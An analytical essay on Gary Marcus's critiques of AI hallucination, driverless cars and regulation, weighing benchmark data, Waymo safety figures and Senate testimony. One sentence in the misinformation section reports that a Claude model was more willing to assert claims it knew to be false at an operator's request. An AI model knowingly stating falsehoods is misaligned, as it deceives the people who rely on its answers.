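# Gary Marcus on AI hallucination, driverless cars and plagiarism by image generators

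## Gary Marcus, his general argument and the regulation he wants

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and one of the best-known critics of the way technology companies build artificial intelligence. He holds that systems which learn statistical patterns from examples are unreliable in ways that more examples do not fix. Three of his critiques have reached a wide public. The first is that language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and are now used to answer questions and write, present false statements as fact, which is usually called hallucination. The second is that driverless cars that handle ordinary traffic well can fail in an edge case, a situation unlike those common in the driving records they learned from. The third, which he and the film artist Reid Southen argued in January 2024, is that image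 generators can produce near-copies of copyrighted films and characters. Each critique combines a diagnosis (what goes wrong and why), some forecasts and a remedy. It helps to judge these separately, because he could be right about a fault and wrong about how soon it will matter or what would fix it.

Marcus came to AI from studying children. His early work compared the mistakes that children and neural networks make with past tenses, and in 1999 he and his colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could learn an abstract, language-like rule in two minutes. He later founded and ran Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought. He became more widely known in May 2023, when he sat beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at a Senate hearing where both men urged politicians to consider regulation, as The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*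 (2025) recounted. He published a book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, in 2024. He also writes a newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, whose subjects in the autumn of 2026 ranged from a fall in the stock market to his meeting with Pope Leo XIV.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

The three critiques share one argument, which Marcus set out at length in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). Deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, uses a network of simple units arranged in layers. A training procedure adjusts the connections between the units until each input tends to yield the right output.

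An invented example shows where he thinks this goes wrong. Suppose a museum lets children under twelve in free and wants a camera at the door to decide who pays. It trains a network on a hundred thousand photographs of past visitors, each labelled "free" or "full price", but with no ages given. The network learns to separate the two groups by whatever differs between them, in this case height, roundness of face and whether the visitor is holding an adult's hand. It is right nearly every time for families like those in the photographs. Then a tall eleven-year-old turns up alone, and it charges her full price. A clerk would have asked for her date of birth and worked out her age. The network has neither her date of birth nor a rule about age, so it can only compare her with earlier visitors. More photographs of ordinary families will not help. Photographs of tall eleven-year-olds would, but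 not with visitors who are unusual in some other way.

Marcus thinks neural networks are good at interpolating, which means filling in between known examples, and poor at extrapolating, which means going beyond them. He grants that in a world of infinite data and computing power there "might be little need for any other technique". So his argument depends on how often cases far from the data come up, which will differ a good deal between, say, a board game and a city street.

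His clearest evidence is an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to return whatever number they received, so that 12 yields 12. The numbers were in binary, written as ones and zeros, and he trained the networks only on even ones. They handled some even numbers they had not seen before but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network returned 14. Even numbers in binary always end in zero, so the output unit for the last digit never had to switch on during training, and it stayed off afterwards. This turned 1111, which is 15, into 1110, which is 14. Adding units or layers made no difference.

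The training examples fitted two rules equally well, "copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit, then write zero", so a network that learns the second has made no mistake by the evidence it had. But people infer the first rule at once, and Marcus's point is more or less that the network lacked whatever makes them do so.

By 2018 he could cite failures in larger systems. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen models that answered questions about a passage of text. When they added a distracting sentence to the passages, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. Researchers at the company Vicarious had found that a program that played the Atari game Breakout failed when they changed the height of the paddle.

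Parts of the 2018 paper are out of date. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. To show that people can do this, he made up the word "schmister", meaning a sister between the ages of ten and twenty-one. Today's language models can use a new word like this after being given a one-sentence definition. They also answer common-sense questions of the kind he considered essentially outside the scope of deep learning, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

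Marcus's broader claim that reliability falls with distance from the training data survives, but it is harder to test than it looks. When a model has trained on much of the internet, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it gave a correct answer by working out a new case or by recalling an old one. Without knowing what was in the data, one can explain any result by how familiar the case was to the model, so no result counts against the theory. Marcus raised the underlying problem himself in 2023, when he told senators that the more a test's subject appears in the data, the less the test reveals, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He demands that companies disclose their training data, which would also provide the means to check his theory.

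The public critiques follow from this technical fault. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview by Leah Hoffmann, Marcus says that because these systems lack explicit representations of things, nobody can give them a rule and rely on them to follow it. A company can tell a model not to hallucinate, or not to use copyrighted material, but on his account the model cannot dependably check its output against the instruction. His critique of driverless cars is simpler. Roads produce odd situations, and if a car relies on resemblance to past situations, there may be none similar enough to guide it.

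### What he would build instead

Marcus's preferred design is neurosymbolic AI, which joins learned networks to explicit rules, facts or logic. At the museum door, a network would read the date of birth on an identity card, which networks do well, and a line of ordinary code would calculate the age and compare it with twelve, so the tall girl would get in free. If the museum raised the age limit to fourteen, somebody would change one number instead of collecting new photographs. In Hoffmann's interview, Marcus likens language models to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System One, which is fast and automatic, and classical, rule-based AI to System Two, which is slow and deliberate.

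Marcus does not want to abandon deep learning. In the 2018 paper he calls it "one tool among many", and he returned to his constructive proposals in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He told Hoffmann only that a hybrid "might get us part of the way there". The difficulty is that somebody has to supply the rules. Ages are printed on cards, but nobody has written down a procedure for separating true sentences from false ones or for deciding what a car should do on every street.

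In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), a commentary for Fortune, Marcus said that pure scaling, or improving models simply by adding data and chips, had failed to produce general intelligence, and that hallucination and unreliability persisted. In May 2026, in remarks quoted by Sedona.biz, he said that AI now relied heavily on neurosymbolic tools and the "harness", the software around a model, as he had predicted. He is partly right. A model that writes and runs a short program to do a sum is using explicit rules for the arithmetic, but the learned model still decides which program to write. Marcus also counts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as neurosymbolic, although it relies mostly on a learned network. With a definition this broad, few successes could count as evidence against him.

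### What he wants from governments

At the hearing of 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules, in plain English. Marcus proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve medicines before companies sell them in the United States. He also proposed a "nimble monitoring agency" with authority to recall products already in use, and public money for research into his technical remedy, AI that can reason about what it is doing.

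In rough outline, a company that wants to release a system widely would submit a safety case for review. This is an argument, with evidence, that the benefits outweigh the harms. Outside scientists would examine it and could ask for more data or further safeguards before the release goes ahead. Marcus thought the risks were too many and moving too fast for existing agencies, and he wanted a new American body at Cabinet level. He was vaguer about what he wanted internationally. In his opening statement he suggested a neutral research centre for AI safety, similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but under questioning he spoke of a global agency to coordinate rules. He argued for the agency on the grounds that companies would not want to train a separate, expensive model for each of 190 countries. When Senator Dick Durbin asked how such a body would get its authority, Marcus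 said this was probably "over my pay grade".

In his written answers of 13 June, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), Marcus adds proposals for audits after release, access for independent scientists, and licensing and watermarking so that investigators can trace a harm to its source. He also asks for a liability framework that covers indirect harms, such as when someone uses a company's tool to mass-produce misinformation. He calls for scrutiny of large fleets of driverless cars as well, and asks that companies license the copyrighted work they train on.

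| Critique | The failure | The harm he sees | The rule he draws from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A language model states falsehoods as fact | Misinformation, false accusations, bad medical advice | Pre-release review, later audits, liability for the maker |
| Driverless cars | A car misjudges an edge case | Danger to the public when fleets grow faster than their reliability | Outside scrutiny before large-scale deployment |
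| Image generators | A system produces near-copies of existing work | Artists lose credit and pay | Opt-in, licensed training data and disclosure of sources |

These rules depend on Marcus's diagnosis to different degrees. If systems fail mainly in unfamiliar cases, a company's own tests will miss much of what matters because they cover only the situations its staff thought of, which is a good reason to bring in outside examiners. But outside examiners can also test only what occurs to them, so on Marcus's own theory the agency that monitors products after release, and can recall them, ought to matter at least as much as the more publicized review. The copyright rule hardly depends on the theory. One can want artists to get paid whether or not models extrapolate, and Marcus himself calls the question of payment "ultimately a moral choice".

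*Taming Silicon Valley* makes Marcus's case to the public and focuses on who bears the harm from AI. In a passage quoted in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), he writes that AI companies want citizens to absorb the "negative externalities" of their products, meaning harms to people who are neither buyer nor seller. His examples include damage to democracy from AI-generated misinformation and kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices. Of his demands, liability answers this complaint most directly, because it would make the companies pay for the harm.

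In late September 2026, President Trump instead signed an agreement that sets out voluntary steps for AI companies and largely lets them police themselves, according to Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. PBS News interviewed Marcus on 29 September, the day technology executives met Trump, for *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A week later, Marcus warned that AI will cost human lives and said that neither self-regulation nor the White House framework is sufficient, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

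Marcus also signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month moratorium. When Senator Josh Hawley described it as a halt to all further AI development, Marcus corrected him, saying that it concerned only systems like GPT-5, the expected successor to OpenAI's best model of the time. He added that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He himself favoured a moratorium on deployment "until we have good safety cases", because he worried about products reaching something like 100 million people without any external review. He thought research could continue, and he was not sure that even the training of the next large model needed to stop. The pause he described to the Senate therefore amounted to pre-release review, in which a system would have to pass before its release to the public.

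### Can AI be both incompetent and dangerous?

Marcus wants a Cabinet-level agency to contain generative AI. This seems to contradict his central belief, as The Star sums it up, that the technology is too flawed to be transformative.

Marcus replies that unreliable systems do harm once people trust them. He told the senators about a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He expected chatbots to give some good medical advice and some bad, which is harmful because the good advice leads people to trust the bad. Nobody would act on advice from a machine that was always wrong. Altman, testifying alongside him, worried that users would exercise less judgement as the models improved, which helps Marcus's case. As a hypothetical example, a system that errs once in twenty answers does little harm if its users check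 everything, but one that errs once in a thousand would put 100,000 errors into circulation each day if it gave 100 million daily answers that nobody checked.

This seems right for harms that come from error, but in the same testimony he also warned of persuasive lies on a new scale, cybercrime and "counterfeit people", a phrase he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. All of these require a machine that is good at something. His position is consistent if he means that the systems' abilities are uneven, so that a system can write fluently and persuasively while being unreliable about what is true. But this means that as models become more capable, more of the danger comes from what they do well, and his diagnosis becomes a smaller part of the case for regulating them.

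Others now make that argument because they fear AI systems that are too capable, whereas Marcus fears systems that are not capable enough. Izaguirre reported that Jacob Coxon, a former engineer at Anthropic, told a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Marcus had responded to Coxon's warnings the month before, in a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. He said that Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do anytime soon, but found the account of thinking inside the laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)". Both men want more oversight, so believing that Marcus has underrated deep learning is not in itself a reason to oppose pre-release review.

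### The cost to smaller developers

A better reason is that review takes money and time, and small companies have less of both. Altman told the hearing that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. A start-up with a year's funding could not do the same and then wait for outside examiners. Altman himself warned against burdens that a company like his could handle but that would be too much for smaller ones. Marcus agreed, and also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules look strict, change little and "keep out the little players". Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue instead.

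Christina Montgomery of IBM proposed regulating high-risk uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A firm with a harmless product would then face few duties. Senator Mazie Hirono replied that people can use the same tool to write a joke or to help with election fraud, so it is hard to know in advance how it will be used.

Marcus answers the cost objection by scaling the duties with the size of the release. In his replies to the senators, he wrote that small deployments for research would need only something like "simple registration", while larger ones would face much greater scrutiny. Altman also wanted to spare small developers, but he would set the threshold by computing power or, preferably, by capability, so that a model able to help create new biological agents would need a licence. Marcus's test fits his diagnosis, since the damage from trusted errors grows with the number of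 people who trust them. It is less well suited to a system that could do great harm even if only a few people used it.

It also protects a university laboratory better than it protects a start-up. Nearly every young company falls between small-scale research and 100 million users. One whose product caught on would have to pass the full review while it was still growing, perhaps against a rival that already had approval. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download have another problem because they do not control how many people use them.

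## Hallucination and misinformation

### Associations instead of records

Marcus attributes hallucination to the way language models store what they learn, in the strengths of a very large number of connections that reflect how words occur together in the training data. In a library catalogue, each book has its own entry, so a librarian can correct one without altering the rest and can see at once when a book has none. Marcus argues in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, a post from May 2025, that language models have no comparable database of records and capture only which words predict which others.

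Marcus gives the example of Harry Shearer, the American actor who played the bass player Derek Smalls in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*. Google's AI Overviews, which puts a written summary above search results, described Shearer as British and called the character David Stanhill. Marcus compares the process to Mad Libs, a party game in which players fill in the blanks in a story. The model in effect has a template for a biography, with slots for nationality, profession and best-known work, and fills each with a likely word. Shearer's name occurs near "Spinal Tap" so often that the model gets his best-known work right. But many entertainers are British, so words about entertainers often occur near "British", and the model gets his nationality wrong. The same process produces the true parts and the false ones, and Marcus says in *Humans versus Machines* that it would produce some errors even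 with perfect data.

Marcus's favourite example is a pet chicken that ChatGPT invented for him. In 2023, according to Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI's moral and technical shortcomings*, Tim Spalding asked ChatGPT to write a biography of Marcus and mention his pet, and the result gave him a chicken named Henrietta. Marcus suspects that the model had picked up *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, a children's book illustrated by Gary Oswalt. A network links both men to the same associations with the name "Gary", rather than keeping a separate entry for each as a catalogue would, so a detail about one could end up in a biography of the other.

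This is a guess, which could be tested by asking the same model about the pets of a few hundred people, some of them called Gary, and counting how often it names a pet Henrietta. Spalding's request also presupposed that Marcus had a pet. Marcus's story may therefore explain why the chicken was called Henrietta, but not why the model supplied a pet instead of replying that it had no information about one.

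Marcus ends the 2025 post by saying that he has warned of hallucinations in neural networks since 2001, the year he published *The Algebraic Mind*. In that book he argues, among other things, that the small networks psychologists were then using as models of the mind have no good way to distinguish individuals from the kinds they belong to. For example, two sisters might have grown up in the same town, gone to the same school and become nurses. If a network represents each of them only by her features and then learns that one has won the lottery, it will also raise its estimate that the other has.

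That is more or less the mechanism Marcus proposes for Henrietta, so his claim is fair as far as the diagnosis goes. But a book about small networks could not show how often a system trained on much of the internet would make such mistakes, or whether it could learn to stay silent, which are now the points in dispute. In *Humans versus Machines* he describes the book more modestly, as explaining what a different way of generalizing might look like.

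### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) try to explain why language models fail to say "I don't know". All but one of them worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They attribute the problem to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. With enough text it can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name or job. It can still learn Einstein's birthday because the date comes up often, but somebody else's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage, even if every sentence it learned from was true. The estimate rests on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things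 that turn up only once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed.

Their proof compares writing with sorting. Suppose somebody mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones and uses the model to sort them, accepting a statement when the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those in the training data. With spelling the model rarely sorts wrongly, so the formula allows an error rate near zero. With birthdays that the data never mention, it can do no better than toss a coin. It sorts half of them wrongly, and twice a half is 1, so nearly everything it writes about them will be false. The two corrections hardly help, because each person has 364 wrong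 dates to one right one, and learning to predict text pushes δ towards zero.

In the second stage developers train the model to give helpful and truthful answers, and here the tests get in the way. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Take a question on which the model has a 10% chance of guessing right. A guess earns 0.1 points on average and abstention earns 0, so a developer who wants high scores will end up with a model that guesses. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess earns 0.1 − (0.9 × 3), or −2.6 points, and abstention is better. With a penalty of L points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which for 3 points is 75%. (The 2025 preprint matches 75% with a penalty of 2, a slip that the later version in *Nature* puts right.)

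OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking that counts only right answers puts o4-mini higher, despite its much higher error rate.

Much of this supports Marcus. Errors arise from the ordinary process of generalizing, even with clean data, as he says. Kalai and colleagues also list questions unlike the training data among the causes, which is his general explanation for AI's failures. To show that hallucination is avoidable, they describe a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, which is very nearly the database of records Marcus asks for.

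GPT-5-thinking-mini is harder for Marcus to explain, because it is a language model with no internal catalogue of people and it still learned to decline to answer about half the time. To avoid inventing a pet chicken for Marcus, a model needs some internal signal of how likely it is to be right, and training that rewards acting on that signal, rather than a record of his pets. Researchers have found such signals inside models, so Marcus goes too far when he says that models "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood".

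In the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave SimpleQA to four leading models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and explained the scoring in each question. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher. But with a 3-point penalty, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. Scores improved when a model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed.

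Rare facts don't account for every hallucination. Marcus cites a study in which models answered 60 questions with the relevant CNN articles supplied, so they didn't have to recall rare facts, and still hallucinated at rates from 15% to 60%. Kalai and colleagues would attribute some mistakes of this sort to a model poorly suited to the task. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

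### What a hallucination rate measures

People can report very different error rates from the same results. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10. It is wrong on 30% of all the questions, but on 75% of the 40 it didn't answer correctly. A user can expect a falsehood 30% of the time. The 75% rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one, and it can be very high even if the model lacks very few answers.

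The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the second definition in its test of factual recall across fields such as law, health and software engineering. In early November 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Anthropic also runs its own tests, without web search or other tools, and reports them in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's testing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of a system card from spring 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% right on Anthropic's 100 hard questions written by people and was unsure about 12.9%.

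The table lists these results, but only rows from the same test are comparable. The wrong-answer figures in the last two rows are calculated from each model's published net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of all that are not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
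| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's hard questions | 60% | 27% | 13% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Carbon, but nearly five times as many wrong ones. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable scores 68 and Carbon 59. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, Fable scores about 2 and Carbon about 45. Definitions of hallucination rate are also easy to mix up. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a figure for Carbon that does not match the 11% on Artificial Analysis' own page, but is close to both the share of all Carbon's responses that are wrong and Argon's rate.

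### Marcus's forecasts

In the May 2025 post, Marcus wrote that the problem was not going away and noted that OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than some of its predecessors. The best results have since improved quickly. In an April 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate was 17% and the highest accuracy was 57%. By early November they were 4% and 68%, even though the testers had removed questions that had become too easy. But the lowest rate and the highest accuracy belong to different models, and a company can lower its rate by making a model decline to answer more often. New releases also don't always improve. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score.

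Marcus was right that hallucination would persist, but wrong if he meant that language models would not get much better at avoiding it. He also wrote that models on their own "may never be able to" check their output reliably, a claim that is hard to refute because it sets no date.

*The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), posted on 13 November, is mostly about money. Marcus accepts that reliability may be improving but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. A falling hallucination rate cannot settle this, because it is a forecast about financial returns. He also says that nobody will be surprised if AI-written code turns out to have caused a large Microsoft outage, but this is only a suspicion. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

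His claim that the systems are still poor at following instructions is better supported. The four models in the *Nature* experiment were told the penalty for an error and still guessed too often. Reliability also involves more than recalling facts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for employees.

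### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a program can catch a model's errors. A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or earlier results. If a model writes a false step, the checker rejects it and the model can try again, so its errors don't end up in accepted proofs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company's newest models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite it in a form such a program can check.

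This answers Marcus's critique with his own remedy, since combining a neural network with a formal checker is neurosymbolic in his sense. The user no longer has to trust the model, only the checker and whoever confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. But the network does more than Marcus's description of word association suggests, because it has to find the steps of the proof. A system that only imitated the look of proofs would be unlikely to produce a long one in which every step passes the checker.

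Mathematics also shows a gap in the theory of hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) explains that, in the framework Kalai's recent work grew out of, a statement counts as a fact only if it belongs to the kind of text the model learned from. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even a new theorem with a correct proof.

Few subjects have a proof checker like Lean, and a claim such as whether Marcus owns a chicken can't be derived from axioms. Where good records exist, claims can be checked against them instead, and models can help. Monperrus (2026) ran a more systematic version of the Henrietta case in *MonperrusBench*, checking what 29 models said about his life against what he knew of it. Leading models, used as judges, scored 0.93 at identifying known falsehoods, where 1 would mean catching every one with no false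 alarms. This is much better than Marcus's claim that models cannot fact-check their own work would suggest, although judging an answer is easier when somebody has already established the truth.

### False stories and what people believe

Hallucination spreads misinformation by accident. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Disinformation is deliberate, and a more accurate model does not stop the person behind it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when an operator's instructions asked for them and it judged the harm to be low, a tendency that a hallucination rate would not measure.

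Marcus warns of both hallucination and misinformation. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (October 2026), he listed phishing scams, "wholesale disinformation" and threats to democracy from governments' subtle influence on language models. People fear wholesale disinformation largely because a model can write a thousand false articles for the price of one. But a false article has to reach people and convince them before it changes a vote. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that the fears were overblown, because people who want false stories already have plenty and most others see few. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half, and thought that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

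The same caution applies to the US midterms of November 2026. A count of AI-made advertisements shows only how many were made. To learn their effect, a researcher would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see them.

Conversations with a chatbot may persuade people more than a flood of fake articles would. In a trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), which Kalai and colleagues cite, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. The model was correcting errors, so the trial does not show that a model could instill false beliefs equally well. But it does suggest that a chatbot can change minds, which makes government influence over models a more serious worry than the fake articles. People bring their own questions to chatbots and often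 don't check the answers.

### Liability and labels

This evidence supports liability more than Marcus's other proposed rules. Developers can choose how often a model guesses, so liability would penalize them for something they can control rather than for an unavoidable property of the technology. It would work like the 3-point penalty in the arithmetic above, but with money instead of points.

Courts already impose such a penalty on some users. One order that Voss describes cost lawyers more than $110,000 for submitting 15 cases that did not exist and eight invented quotations. That seems reasonable for lawyers, who have a duty to check and can look a case up. Penalizing a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug is less reasonable, and Marcus's demand that the maker pay is stronger in that case. But a company facing large damages may make its model abstain too much. With a penalty of 9 points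 for a wrong answer, a model should withhold any answer it is less than 90% sure of, and a patient with no doctor nearby might well want one that is 80% likely to be right.

Labels do less against misinformation, because a label saying that AI made an article doesn't show whether the article is true, and anyone running a disinformation campaign has every reason to remove it. Labels work better for honest uses of AI, such as an illustration that readers might mistake for a photograph. For hallucination, a label on the model itself would be more useful. It would list the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that companies couldn't report only the more flattering rate.

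## Driverless cars

### Snow, parades and wet concrete

In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, written for the website Edge, Marcus (2016) said that driverless cars did well in clear weather in Palo Alto, California, but badly in snow, in rain or in unfamiliar situations. He doubted that a car used to Palo Alto's relaxed drivers would cope with New York's. He also said that a person who has seen few parades can still reason that there are a lot of people in the road and that it would be best to stop and wait. A car might do the same, or it might be confused because the crowd doesn't match what it has stored about individual people. Marcus said that a shop does well enough if it recommends three books you like and a fourth you don't, but a car has to be right almost every time.

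On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, allowed Waymo and Cruise to run driverless taxis across San Francisco at all hours. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise belonged to General Motors. Within about a week a robotaxi drove into wet concrete and got stuck. Marcus wrote in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* that however much data the companies collect, "there's always something new".

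In the same essay, Marcus granted that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016. Edge cases can therefore become ordinary ones, so his argument depends on new ones always appearing. They probably will, but a car can cope with them if each is rare and the car does something harmless when it meets one. Getting stuck in concrete, for example, is mostly a nuisance. His argument also requires that edge cases make the cars dangerous, or too unreliable to be worth having.

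### The people outside the car

Around the time of the concrete incident, about ten robotaxis stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their operations centre. That autumn Marcus wrote mainly about the role of such centres. In October California withdrew Cruise's permission to drive without a safety driver, after one of its cars had dragged a woman along a street. It then emerged that Cruise's cars often called on remote assistance and that the company had more support staff than vehicles. In *Rethinking "driverless cars"*, Marcus concluded that this was driver assistance with the assistant outside the car. Every published comparison with human drivers had therefore measured cars that humans were helping, and he considered these comparisons a "farce" without data on that help.

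Engineers grade driving automation by level. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while a person supervises constantly. At Level 4 it needs no human driver within set areas and conditions, and at Level 5 it could drive itself anywhere a person could drive. Marcus contrasted Level 5 with driver assistance and skipped Level 4. Waymo told a Senate committee in February 2026 that it provides Level 4 automation. Waymo says its software requests advice from staff, such as a path around an obstacle, and can reject the answer. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety expert Philip Koopman suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help.

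Marcus is right that remote help complicates any claim about autonomy, but he goes too far in saying that nobody can assess safety without knowing how much help there was. People crossing the road care about the risk of being hit, and the crash rate already reflects the remote staff's help. Data on that help would show how much of the safety record is due to the software, and whether crashes would increase on a day when the staff could not keep up.

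Waymo's crash record is good. The company told Senator Edward Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Its letter is in the same file as Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a driverless truck company's reply. In 2025, the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles. The method compares Waymo's crashes per million miles with an estimate, drawn from crash records, of the rate for human drivers on similar roads.

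These comparisons are limited because the company does the analysis and decides where its cars go. Deaths are also too rare to compare. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year and some 40,000 people die in crashes, roughly one for every 80 million miles, so average human driving would produce only one or two deaths in 127 million miles.

Still, Waymo has passed a mark that Marcus once set. He said, as quoted in O'Reilly's *Architects of Intelligence*, that adding data might bring driving in Manhattan to 99.99% accuracy, which would be much worse than humans. He didn't say what the percentage measured. If it was the share of miles driven without a failure, 99.99% would mean one failure every 10,000 miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo had 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles in California between July and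 September 2026. That is one every 166,000 miles, counting even the slightest contact. The difference is large, although California isn't Manhattan and not every failure ends in a collision.

### Seventy staff for three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over 4 million miles a week. That is some 57,000 miles a week for each of the 70 positions. A single car driven non-stop at 25 mph would cover 4,200 miles a week (25 × 168), so each position corresponds to nearly fourteen cars in constant motion, more than one person could drive. Human Progress, an advocacy site, cites the ratio of 70 to 3,000 as proof that the cars are not remote-controlled. That seems right, although 43 cars per person overstates the workload because many are parked or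 charging.

The published staffing figure doesn't show how often the staff help. Each post covers about 340 miles of driving an hour. If each request took 30 seconds and requests came without a pause, one person could answer 120 in that hour, or one about every three miles. If the same person answered only one request in the hour, the rate would be one every 340 miles.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Markey's office, says that he asked seven companies for their actual rate of remote assistance and all of them refused. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It also argued in its letter that a raw count would mislead, because its cars ask for context even when they could confidently proceed, and resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. Earlier evidence conflicts. In his questions to the companies, Markey cited an anonymous former Waymo operator who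 reported in 2021 having to intervene about 30 times a day, but Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The operator and Waymo may have counted different things.

California's data narrow the range a little. Hubbard gives 161,824 remote-assistance stops for July to September 2026, or one every 206 miles, which is about eight hours of driving at 25 mph. In 2023 Marcus had offered "hourly" as an example of heavy reliance. These stops appear to be the "stoppage events" defined in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which last at least 30 seconds and leave the car unable to proceed without outside help. That definition excludes quick answers and advice to moving cars, so staff probably help more often than once every 206 miles. The rate was the same as in the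 previous quarter, although Waymo had told Markey that requests per mile were falling and would keep falling. Both could be true, because requests and stops are different measures.

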